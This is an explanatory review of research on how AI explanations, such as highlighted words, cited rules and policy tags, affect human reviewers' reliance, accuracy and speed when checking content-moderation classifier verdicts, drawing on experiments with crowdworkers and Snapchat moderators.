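# How AI explanations affect people who review model decisions in content moderation and similar high-volume tasks

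## Reviewing model decisions at scale, and how help is measured

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, comments, images and accounts comply with a platform's rules. Large platforms screen what users post with a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as "breaks the rules" and "does not", and people review some of what it flags. Fact-checking organisations and companies that label data for machine learning work in a similar way. In each case, a person looks at an item and the model's verdict, accepts or overturns the verdict, and moves on to the next one.

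Many systems also show the reviewer an explanation of the model's verdict, such as a few highlighted words, a cited rule or a paragraph of reasoning. Designers hope that reviewers will use it to catch the model's mistakes while leaving its correct verdicts alone. Experiments are needed to test whether they do, and much of the difficulty is in measurement, because the same behaviour can count as a benefit in one experiment and a harm in another.

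A reviewer is anyone who makes the final decision on an item after seeing a model's output. Some reviewers are moderators, who are either employed by a platform or, as on Reddit, volunteers. But most of the experimental evidence comes from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and other laypeople. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) surveys 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used such participants.

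### How a moderation queue runs

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with moderators at Snapchat, describes how moderation is usually divided between automatic systems and people. Automatic systems scan posts for violations and immediately remove whatever they flag with high confidence. Trained moderators review lower-confidence flags, posts that users report, and appeals from users who think a removal was wrong.

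Somebody has to decide how confident the software must be to act alone. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) train a second model to estimate whether a language model's verdict can be trusted. Its inputs include the probabilities the language model assigned to its own output, how widely those probabilities were spread, and indicators of where the uncertainty came from, such as ambiguous content. The system sends risky items to a person and handles the rest itself, weighing the cost of human review against the cost of errors.

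Larger operations add a large language model as a middle layer. Running it on every post is too slow and expensive, so small, fast models handle most of the traffic and pass on sarcasm, cultural references and complicated harassment. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. They find that language models also help reviewers by summarising long comment threads or video transcripts and drafting a reason that refers to the policy.

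Newer classifiers give a written reason along with each decision. The system in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) takes in an instruction, the text of a policy and the content to be judged, along with details such as the account's bio, stated country and follower count. It outputs a label (violation or non-violation), a probability for that label, and the chain of written reasoning that led to it. Older classifiers gave only a score, so designers who wanted an explanation had to build one. Here the text already exists, so showing it to reviewers takes almost no extra work.

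*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long moderation labels took to appear on posts on Bluesky, a social network that says it uses both people and AI to moderate. Some labels were applied in large numbers within seconds, which points to automation. Others, including "threat", "rude" and outright takedowns, tended to take much longer, which points to human involvement. This division of labour is inferred from timing, and a slow label could in principle come from a slow automated system, but the inference fits the company's description.

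Meta is quickly shifting moderation work from people to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would use fewer outside moderators. Language models had already replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. People still handle complex, context-dependent cases, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026), and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to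 Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

Easy items never reach the review queue, so reviewers see explanations only for the items on which the model's advice is least reliable.

### Low stakes, many times over

A wrong decision on one post does the platform little harm and the reviewer almost none, but posts keep arriving, so even a small error rate produces many errors. Calabrese and colleagues found that Snapchat moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. At the overall average pace, one moderator reviews almost 200 posts an hour, so an error rate of one in ten would mean about 20 wrong decisions an hour.

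The typical item is low-stakes for the operator, but a user can lose an account with ten years of photographs on it. Errors do little harm only if there is a working way to reverse them. Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that reversals had become much harder to get, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Records from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, give a rough idea of the scale. Infobae reports that only 98 of the group's 296 cases with a reported appeal in the first half of 2026 had a documented response.

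The main constraint on explanations is that reviewers have only seconds for each decision. A written reason that takes four seconds to read adds more than a fifth to the average decision time at Snapchat. Reviewers may well skip it, and skipping can be sensible, since reading is worthwhile only if checking prevents enough errors to justify the time it takes.

### What the screen can show

Advice is the model's verdict on an item, as shown to the reviewer. An explanation is anything on the screen presented as the reason for that verdict. Explanations take several forms, which are easiest to tell apart using a single example, such as the post "immigrants are parasites" from Calabrese and colleagues.

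A feature attribution marks the parts of the input that most influenced the verdict, usually by highlighting words. Here it might highlight "parasites" and leave the reviewer to work out what is wrong with the word. A cited rule shows the policy paragraph on dehumanising speech, in the same words for every post that breaks the rule, without pointing to anything in this one. Tags link words in the post to parts of the rule, marking "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Free text, which language models produce, would say in a sentence or two that the post likens a group of people to vermin and that the policy forbids this.

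An explanation in any of these forms is faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict, but an unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible. Some of the most faithful explanations in moderation come from very crude software. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied the moderation logs of Reddit communities, where a rule-based bot called AutoModerator does much of the initial moderation. In one case, the bot removed a comment containing the words "too entrenched in education". The logged reason was a ban on transgender topics, and the matching string was "tren". Because that explanation is completely faithful, anyone who reads it can quickly see that the removal was a mistake.

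A fluent explanation from a language model is not guaranteed to reflect the model's internal reasoning, and Kath and colleagues list this divergence among the field's open problems. A model can also give a bad reason for a right verdict, or a plausible-sounding reason for a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis point to work by Morrison and colleagues on both cases.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is what a person does with the system's advice. Trust calibration is how closely a person's confidence in the model's answers matches how often those answers are right. Someone who expects a model to be right nine times in ten when it is right six times in ten is badly calibrated, however careful their individual decisions are.

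People's reported attitudes to an AI system are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with it. People who reported relying on the system more also used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less. A questionnaire showing that reviewers like an explanation, or trust the model more because of it, is therefore weak evidence of how the explanation affects their decisions.

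Reviewers' behaviour can go wrong through over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a reviewer is doing this, because one who accepts everything from a 95% accurate model will be right 95% of the time without telling good verdicts from bad.

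How often reviewers agree with the model is a poor behavioural measure of its influence, though an obvious one, because reviewers can often agree with advice they haven't looked at. Suppose a task has two possible labels, a reviewer would be right on 85% of items unaided, the model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Without looking at the advice, the reviewer would still agree with the model on 78% of items (76.5% where both are right and 1.5% where both are wrong).

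To see reliance, an experimenter has to know what the reviewer thought first. The standard design has the reviewer decide, then see the advice, then decide again. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, which names four outcomes:

| First decision | Advice | What the reviewer does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
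| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of items on which the reviewer switched to the AI's advice, among those where the reviewer was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which the reviewer kept their own answer, among items where they were initially right and the advice was wrong. An ideal reviewer scores 1 on both.

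The four-outcome scheme leaves out every item on which the reviewer's first decision matches the model's advice, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the model or already had the same opinion. In the example with 78% agreement, the scheme therefore counts only 220 of 1,000 items. On 135 of them the advice could correct a reviewer's mistake, and on the other 85 it could cause one. The omission also makes the scheme's definition of "over-reliance" narrower than the usual one. In Raees and Papangelis's comparison, traditional scoring treats a reviewer who starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and stays wrong as having over-relied, while the four-outcome scheme excludes the case.

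How often people switch their answers is as poor a measure of whether explanations help as how often they agree with the model, because a switch can correct a mistake or introduce one. Yet eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's survey report agreement rates, and eight report switching rates.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used the two-step design at least in part, and only four showed the advice from the start. In a live queue, the model's verdict is usually already on the screen when the moderator opens the item, and no platform wants to pay for two decisions on each post. Asking for a first decision also makes people think about the item before the model can influence them, which may well by itself reduce over-reliance. The two-step experiments are therefore better at showing how advice affects a person's thinking than at predicting what a reviewer will do at 18 seconds a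 post.

### From reliance to accuracy

When reviewers give only a final decision, an experimenter can still separate the items on which the advice was right from those on which it was wrong. Three numbers then determine the result. Let p be the model's accuracy, r the share of items that reviewers decide correctly when the advice is right, and s the share that they decide correctly when it is wrong. Then

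final accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·s

On a two-label task, 1 − r is the rate of under-reliance and 1 − s the rate of over-reliance.

Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 items. Without explanations, reviewers accept 92% of the right verdicts (r = 0.92) and catch half of the wrong ones (s = 0.50), so they get 828 + 50 = 878 items right, or 87.8%. With an explanation that makes the model more persuasive, r rises to 0.96 and s falls to 0.35, so they get 864 + 35 = 899 right, or 89.9%. The explanation has helped by about two points, although reviewers would have done slightly better, at 90%, by accepting every verdict.

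If the same reviewers use a model that is right half the time, their accuracy without explanations is 460 plus 250 out of 1,000, or 71%. With explanations, it is 480 plus 175, or 65.5%. Explanations now lower accuracy by 5.5 points, even though the reviewers behave as they did with the previous model.

| Model accuracy (p) | Reviewers without explanations | Reviewers with explanations | Model alone |
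|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87.8% | 89.9% | 90% |
| 0.79 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 71.0% | 65.5% | 50% |

The gain of 0.04 on right verdicts and the loss of 0.15 on wrong ones cancel out at p ≈ 0.79. These explanations will therefore appear to help in an experiment where the model is wrong on fewer than about 21% of the items, and to hurt in one where it is wrong on more. Experimenters have good reason to include more errors, because a participant who judges 50 items from a model that is 90% accurate sees only five wrong verdicts, which is very little data for estimating s. But the overall accuracy they report then applies to a model too inaccurate to deploy.

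The last column of the table matters for a stricter standard called complementary performance, which means that the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. At p = 0.90, reviewers don't meet this standard with or without explanations. At p = 0.50, they are clearly more accurate than the model, but the experimenter also needs to know their accuracy without the model to tell whether they meet the standard.

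Experiments are much more informative when they report results separately for right and wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people got one combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when the advice was broken down by type of input. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, they correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. The result also does not show that explanations were harmless when the advice was wrong, because the interval for the change in overriding is wide enough to allow a real fall.

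When the formula from an experiment is applied to a real queue, p should be the model's accuracy on the items people see, which can be far below its overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95% of all posts and decides without review on the 80% about which it is most confident, where it is right 99% of the time. It is then right on only 79% of the posts left for people. That is the crossover point in the example, where the explanations make no difference to accuracy.

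How often a classifier's flags are right also depends on the base rate, which is the share of items in a queue that belong to a class, such as posts that break the rules. In the standard medical example, which von Felten and colleagues give, mammography detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. If a classifier had the same two rates and 1% of posts broke the rules, its flags would also be right about 7% of the time. If half the posts broke the rules, its flags would be right 89% of the time.

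The formula holds for whatever p, r and s an experiment records, but r and s may change when p does. People who repeatedly notice a model's mistakes probably grow warier of it, and von Felten and colleagues found that a lopsided mix of verdicts can itself disrupt reliance. The 65.5% in the example assumes that reviewers would behave the same way with a worse model, but real reviewers might adjust.

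### Who decides what counts as right

Every quantity in the formula requires a ground truth, the label that an experiment counts as correct. A puzzle with one solution has a clear ground truth, but in moderation the label comes from a policy, an expert or a majority of raters, and these sources can give different labels.

Calabrese and colleagues use the policy as the standard because a platform has to make a single decision about each post. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to apply the policy, and in their experiment crowdworkers had supplied the labels. Individual professional moderators who saw only the post scored between 73.13% and 92.13% against these labels. The researchers acknowledge that platforms treat such moderators' decisions as the ground truth, whereas here the labels came from people with less training. Some of the moderators' apparent errors may therefore be errors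 in the labels.

Alipour and colleagues measured how often moderators disagree. They collected about 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities over five years, and called a case disputed when at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on the same item. In a typical dispute, AutoModerator removes a comment because of a word filter, a volunteer restores it, and a second volunteer removes it again. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of all actions. The communities had opted in to public logging and were mostly political or controversial, so the figure may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

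In some of those disputes, the correct decision isn't in doubt. Almost half involved a bot, and in a large share of these, people were correcting a crude filter's mistakes, as when a volunteer restored the comment containing "entrenched". When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95% of the time, while human moderators who acted first approved the item in 69% of cases.

When moderators disagree with each other, trolling, brigading (users of one community descending on another to disrupt it) and harassment make up a larger share of the disputed cases than of the undisputed ones. These offences depend on intent, which is often unclear from the text. Alipour and colleagues count the last action in the log as correct because it stood, but the last moderator may simply be more senior. When one moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 days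 more experience in the role. Standards also vary between communities. A filter for the word "idiot" removed a comment whose writer was calling himself one, and moderators in the political communities rarely reversed removals of that kind.

Language models had particular trouble with cases on which people disagreed. Alipour and colleagues gave six models the community's rules and asked each to approve or remove comments, on a sample with equal numbers of both outcomes. They measured performance with macro-F1, on which random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on cases in which a person had corrected a bot, and 0.51 on disputes among humans. It did no better on bot decisions that nobody had reversed, which are ambiguous for a different reason: an unreversed removal may be correct, or it may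 be a mistake that nobody noticed.

If a model's apparent errors are most common where moderators disagree, doubtful labels will be concentrated among the items on which its advice counts as wrong. The formula's s is calculated only from those items, and there are few of them when the model is good. In the earlier example of reviewers with explanations and a 90% accurate model, a second expert panel might side with the model on 20 of the 100 verdicts counted as wrong. If the reviewers treated those 20 like the rest, they accepted 13 and rejected 7. Relabeling these 20 items, 2% of the total, would raise the reviewers' accuracy from 89.9% to 90.5% and the model's from 90% to 92%, so the reviewers' shortfall would grow from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

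Claims about live systems also depend on what counts as a mistake. Meta says that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more actual violations. The Decoder reports that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so showing that they make fewer mistakes than those reviewers requires a standard other than those decisions. The figures come from internal tests, and Infobae found no description of what Meta had counted as an error.

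## Highlighted words in toxic comments

An obvious way to explain why a classifier flagged a comment as toxic is to highlight the offending words. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to build software that finds those words, in which 91 teams submitted valid entries. The organisers expected highlights to help moderators spot the objectionable parts of a post, especially a long one, and approve or reject the classifier's decision more easily.

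In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether highlighted words helped 480 crowdworkers judge whether comments were toxic. Adding highlights to the model's verdict made people faster but no more accurate. Highlights also affected which mistakes people made, an effect that matters for moderation but doesn't show up in average accuracy.

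### Where the highlights come from

The highlights came from a neural network that Carton, Mei and Resnick built to find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (*Extractive Adversarial Networks*, 2018). The network's generator marks each word in a comment to be kept or hidden. Its predictor then scores the comment from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic) using only the kept words, which are the highlights. Because the score can't depend on unhighlighted words, these highlights are more faithful than those from methods that approximate a finished model from outside. They still don't show why the generator kept those words.

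Training adjusts the generator to minimise a cost with four terms:

cost = [f(x, z) − y]² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₁λ₂ Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁| + λ₃[f₂(x, 1 − z) − f₂(x, 0)]²

Here x is the comment, y its true toxicity score, z the string of 1s and 0s, and f the predictor. The λs weight the terms. The first term grows as the predicted score gets further from the true one. The second grows with the number of highlighted words. The third grows with the number of breaks between highlighted and plain text, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words.

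The last term uses a second predictor, f₂, which predicts the score from the hidden words alone. The term is smallest when f₂ does no better than it would with no text. If a comment contains two insults and the generator keeps only one, f₂ can detect the other and the term increases. Carton and colleagues added this term because a moderator who sees one of two insults has only part of the evidence against the comment.

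With ordinary settings, the model's score when nothing is highlighted would start near 0.5. The researchers set it to 0.05 instead, because a comment containing no attack should score close to 0. As a result, readers can inspect the red words that come with a "toxic" verdict, but a "non-toxic" verdict usually has no marks to inspect.

The highlights were good by the usual standard. Forty undergraduates marked the personal attacks in 1,089 comments, and the researchers compared the model's highlights with the students' majority choice using F1. This score combines the share of highlighted words that the majority had marked with the share of the majority's marked words that were highlighted. The model scored 0.53 and the average student 0.55. The 2020 experiment therefore didn't test an obviously bad highlighter, although it deliberately used many comments that the model had misjudged.

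### Two groups of workers and six screens

In the first phase of the 2020 experiment, 108 crowdworkers gave their own opinion of Wikipedia comments on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The comments came in two sets of 48, and 54 people rated each set. The share of raters who called a comment toxic or very toxic became its ground truth.

In the second phase, 480 other crowdworkers each took one set and predicted how the first group had rated each comment, choosing one of four ranges for the share of raters who found it toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Workers earned five cents for each correct prediction on top of a base payment of $1.25.

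Carton and colleagues divided these participants into six groups of 80. One group saw only the comment, another saw highlights without the model's verdict, and a third saw the verdict without highlights. The other three groups saw the verdict with highlights, which marked either everything the generator kept, only the passage that best supported the model's score, or individual words from a much simpler keyword model. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the model was "not entirely reliable".

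The researchers took 12 comments from each range, aiming for half with a right verdict and half with a wrong one. A random set of 48 would have contained about seven wrong verdicts and very few toxic comments, because on the full dataset the model chose the right range 86% of the time and about 90% of comments had a toxicity score below one half.

That balance relied on the dataset's original labels, which came from about ten raters per comment on a different platform. Against the new labels, the model was right on only 36 of the 96 comments (37.5%). This can easily happen with such narrow ranges, since one changed vote among ten raters moves a comment's score by ten percentage points.

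### Accuracy, agreement and speed

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no verdict | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Verdict, no highlights | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Verdict and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
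| Verdict and one highlighted passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Verdict and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
| *Model alone* | 37.5% | – | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

The two error columns add up to the share of wrong answers in each row, so a false negative here must mean a guess that was too low and a false positive one that was too high, each as a share of all judgements. The usual rates would instead divide by the number of toxic or non-toxic comments.

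Accuracy was 54.4% without the model's verdict, 52.5% with it, and 52.4% when highlights were added. Neither difference was statistically significant. All five groups with some form of help did worse than the group with none. This may not mean that help lowers accuracy, because all five were compared with the same 80 people, who may have happened to be unusually good at the task.

Participants who never saw the model's verdict matched it 43.2% of the time. Showing it raised agreement to 53.5%. With highlights, agreement was 53.3%. Highlights therefore did not generally increase deference here, although Carton and colleagues had warned in 2018 that explanations might make people overconfident in a model's predictions.

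Seeing the model's verdict made people more likely to choose its answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the model is right, agreeing with it and answering correctly are the same thing, so any gap between accuracy and agreement comes from the 62.5% of comments on which it was wrong. Unaided participants' accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher than their agreement with the model. Dividing that gap by 0.625 shows that, on the comments the model got wrong, they chose the correct range about 18 points more often than the model's range. People who saw the verdict instead chose the model's wrong range about 1.6 points more often than the correct one. With full highlights as well, they still chose it 1.4 points more often, so the highlights did almost nothing to restore people's ability to resist wrong verdicts.

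Highlights did save time compared with showing the verdict alone. The verdict alone added 1.7 seconds per comment, or nearly half an hour over 1,000 comments, presumably because people had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding full highlights removed that delay, but people who saw both were only about as fast as those who saw neither, and no more accurate. When the researchers excluded 22 participants with unusually low accuracy, the time saved by highlights remained statistically significant, while the delay from the verdict became borderline (p = 0.067).

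*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) found a larger reduction in decision time when crowdworkers sorted long research abstracts by topic without seeing a model's verdict. When 83% of the abstracts had useful highlights, the median decision time on the longer pages fell from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and median accuracy stayed at 67%. Workers without highlights were more likely to abandon the task at the start, so those who stayed may have been more committed, which could have hidden a small gain in accuracy from the highlights. In an easier sorting task, mostly unhelpful highlights made workers less accurate than having none.

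### What the design can and can't rule out

An inaccurate model is useful in this kind of experiment because participants can't improve their accuracy merely by deferring to it. Carton and colleagues point out that such gains were possible in earlier experiments by Lai and Tan and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where the model was more accurate than the participants. Here, a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 37.5%, well below the unaided average. Highlights could raise accuracy only by helping people reject bad verdicts more often than good ones.

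This design made the task less realistic. The model was wrong more often than right on the comments participants saw, and those comments were far more toxic than usual. The researchers think this probably made participants more sceptical of the model and changed their sensitivity to toxicity. Someone working with an 86% accurate model might rely on highlights quite differently.

The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. The researchers chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy. The measured change was 0.1 points, so a five-point benefit from highlights is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points. Two points would mean 20 more correct decisions in every 1,000, which might well be worth having from a feature that also saves time.

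### What people miss when nothing is marked

Highlights without a verdict had the clearest effect on errors. They raised false negatives from 27.6% to 35.3% and cut false positives from 17.9% to 13.3%, both statistically significant changes. Over 48 comments, that means about four more guesses that were too low and two fewer that were too high.

Carton and colleagues think that people concentrate on the highlighted text and neglect the rest, which sometimes contains toxicity that the model missed. For example, a reader who relies on the highlights would have no reason to look closely at a sarcastic comment from the 2018 work, which remarked on an anarchist who supports "intellectual property" and ended with "amazing". About 30% of raters had considered it an attack, but the model gave it 0.057, barely above the score for a comment with nothing highlighted.

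Highlights tended to make participants agree less often with the model's toxic verdicts and more often with its non-toxic ones. These shifts offset each other, so overall agreement hardly changed. Participants were somewhat willing to dispute words the model had highlighted, but they seldom questioned a lack of highlights.

This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't record where people looked. The instructions described the highlights as the algorithm's attempt to mark toxic content, so some participants may have read the whole comment and taken the lack of red as evidence that it was harmless. People would finish sooner whether they skipped the unmarked text or stopped worrying about it, so the time saving doesn't show which they did.

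The evidence is also weaker for the screen moderators usually see, which already shows the model's verdict. Adding full highlights to that screen raised false negatives from 31.5% to 33.7% and lowered false positives from 16.0% to 13.9%. These changes were in the same direction as before, but neither was significant.

If the effect does carry over, it matters most for posts that a classifier passed and a user then reported. Those posts have few highlighted words or none, and a lack of highlights is weak evidence that a post contains no subtle abuse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments in its test set, and the missed ones tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. Its false alarms were often political or emotional comments with strong wording. Highlighting would therefore give a reviewer something to question in many false alarms,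 but very little in the misses.

Graded highlighting might reduce the problem, but Carton and colleagues only tested highlights that were either on or off. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016), people searched grids of digits containing up to two targets, and graded highlighting, if anything, let them stop sooner with fewer misses. The paper also cites medical evidence that all-or-nothing highlighting can increase misses. However, finding a digit in a grid is very different from noticing sarcasm, and the right words will get even a faint highlight only if the model gives them some weight.

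### Why simple keywords did as well

The keyword highlights came from a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight regardless of context, so "morons" always counted as toxic. A separate neural network produced the verdict, so the highlights didn't necessarily match it and were not faithful explanations of it. Participants were nevertheless about as accurate with them as with the full highlights (51.8% against 52.4%), and their speed and level of agreement were practically the same.

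The most likely explanation is that people used the highlights to find rude words, rather than as evidence of how the model reached its decision. A word list can find rude words nearly as well as a neural network. In Pavlopoulos and colleagues' competition, most of the toxic passages in the training data were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". A word-list method scored 64.98 out of 100 at finding the passages, and the winning system scored 70.83. A platform that wants highlights only to speed up reading probably doesn't need them to show accurately how the model reached its decision.

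However, this comparison was not a strong test of faithfulness. The model rated about half of the comments non-toxic, so all three versions highlighted little or nothing in them, and the researchers hadn't chosen the other comments to make the versions differ. A fairer test would use comments where the faithful highlights show that the model relied on the wrong words.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined commercial moderation services with a feature-attribution method and found that words such as "gay", "jews" and "disabled" were among the strongest contributors when the services mistook harmless sentences for hate speech. If a reviewer sees a neutral sentence with only "gay" highlighted, the mistake is as obvious as when the Reddit bot removed "entrenched" for containing "tren". Highlighting words from a list of insults would mark nothing in the same sentence, so the reviewer couldn't see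 what went wrong. Faithful attribution is probably more useful for finding faults like this across many posts than for helping someone judge each post in ten seconds.

Even that use has produced mixed results. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for moderation. Most wrote rules for when to trust a classifier. The system would report a comment if it contained the keyword and the classifier called it toxic. Some of these workers saw only the classifier's verdicts on sample comments, while others also saw highlighted words or a list of the words that influenced the classifier most overall. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the rules' precision, which is the share of reported comments that were toxic.

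The word list helped people write rules faster, largely by giving them words to copy. On Reddit comments, which differed from the classifier's training data, it also lowered the combined precision of each person's rules compared with showing only the verdicts. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list steered people towards a common swear word that reliably signals an attack in Wikipedia comments but often appears in harmless Reddit comments. The list may therefore have been a poor guide to writing rules for Reddit even if it described the classifier accurately.

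### Guessing a consensus and applying a policy

Carton and colleagues offer another reason why highlights failed to improve accuracy. Most people can find the rude words in a comment without help, but they struggle to predict how other people will react to them. Highlighting "morons" doesn't help them judge whether 40% or 60% of raters will object.

Information that bears on that question can help. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people guessed whether a majority of raters had called a conversation with a chatbot toxic. Everyone saw the labels that one demographic group had given. Participants who saw only those labels were right 49.8% of the time, and a prediction from a strong model didn't help them (48.2%). Accuracy rose to 60.9% when they saw short descriptions of features in the conversation that a language model had learned to select because they added information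 missing from the group's labels. That is well above the other conditions, though still low for a question with two possible answers. Unlike highlights, which show what advice was based on, these descriptions gave participants reasons to depart from the existing advice.

Moderators apply written rules, usually with training and often after a user report, while these participants guessed strangers' opinions of comments taken out of their conversations. Carton and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that both tasks require people to weigh their intuitions against an outside standard. But participants could not look up the consensus they were guessing, whereas a moderator can look up a policy, and an explanation can point to the relevant part of it, as highlights labelled with policy categories do.

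The four-range scale also counts many mistakes that wouldn't affect a moderation decision. A participant who guesses that over 75% of raters found a comment toxic, when the true figure is 70%, is wrong in this experiment, but a platform that removed everything most people considered toxic would take the comment down either way. A shift from 55% to 45% would keep the comment up, so a tendency to guess too low would matter most near 50%.

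## Policy tags shown to content moderators

Calabrese and colleagues tested policy tags, which link words in a post to parts of a rule, on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. The moderators reviewed some posts with tags, some with the text of the rule the post allegedly broke, and some with no explanation. Tags made the moderators 7.4% faster. The rule text made almost no difference to their speed, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. In a later experiment with crowdworkers, tags raised accuracy but slowed the workers down.

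### How a rule becomes a set of tags

The posts and tags came from the PLEAD dataset. To build it, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, broke a hate speech policy into parts. A post breaks the rule against dehumanisation only if it contains a target, a protected characteristic such as religion or immigration status, and a dehumanising comparison. "Immigrants are parasites" contains all three. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison, but it isn't hate speech under this policy because being an artist isn't a protected characteristic. Another tag, "negative stance", marks words that reject a hateful statement, and a post with that tag doesn't break the policy either.

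Calabrese and colleagues compared showing moderators a post alone, with the cited rule, or with tags. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the cited rule would describe in general terms content that attacks people for a protected characteristic by likening them to insects. The tags would mark the words in the post that match each part of the rule. The researchers call the cited rule a generic explanation and the tags a structured one.

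A model can tag a post first and then derive its verdict from the tags by a fixed procedure, so that the tags faithfully explain the verdict. But the Snapchat moderators saw tags from crowdworkers, not a model. Three crowdworkers had tagged each post, and an expert had checked half of their work and approved more than 90% of what they checked for almost every type of tag.

### The Snapchat experiment

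Each moderator judged 2,400 different posts, 800 on each screen. The order of the screens varied between moderators, and each block of 800 posts appeared on each screen about a third of the time, so an easy block couldn't favour one kind of explanation. None of the moderators were new hires. The researchers told them that the platform was recording their times and asked them to judge the post regardless of whether the explanation was right.

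On each screen, 80 of the 800 posts broke no rule but had explanations that marked them as violations. Another 80 broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The researchers edited these errors by hand to make them plausible, because they feared that silly mistakes would lead the moderators to ignore explanations altogether. One post mentioned the writer's trans boyfriend and called Muslim countries "full of terrorists", and the altered tags marked the boyfriend as the target. In another, the writer repeated an insult to women and answered it with "Shut up". The researchers removed the negative-stance tag from the answer, so the remaining tags made the post look like a violation.

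To estimate the effect on speed, they used a statistical model that allowed for the length of each post and each moderator's usual pace.

| | Cited rule | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Standard error | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
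| Said they used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored it | 3 | 2 |

The cited rule had no significant effect (p = 0.94), most likely because moderators seldom read it. The description of the rule for "immigrants are parasites" is 32 words long and would take most people around eight seconds to read. If moderators had read a description of that length on every post, their average time would have risen by far more than 0.02 seconds. In the survey afterwards, 80% said they consulted the rule only when in doubt, which makes sense for people who know the policy by heart.

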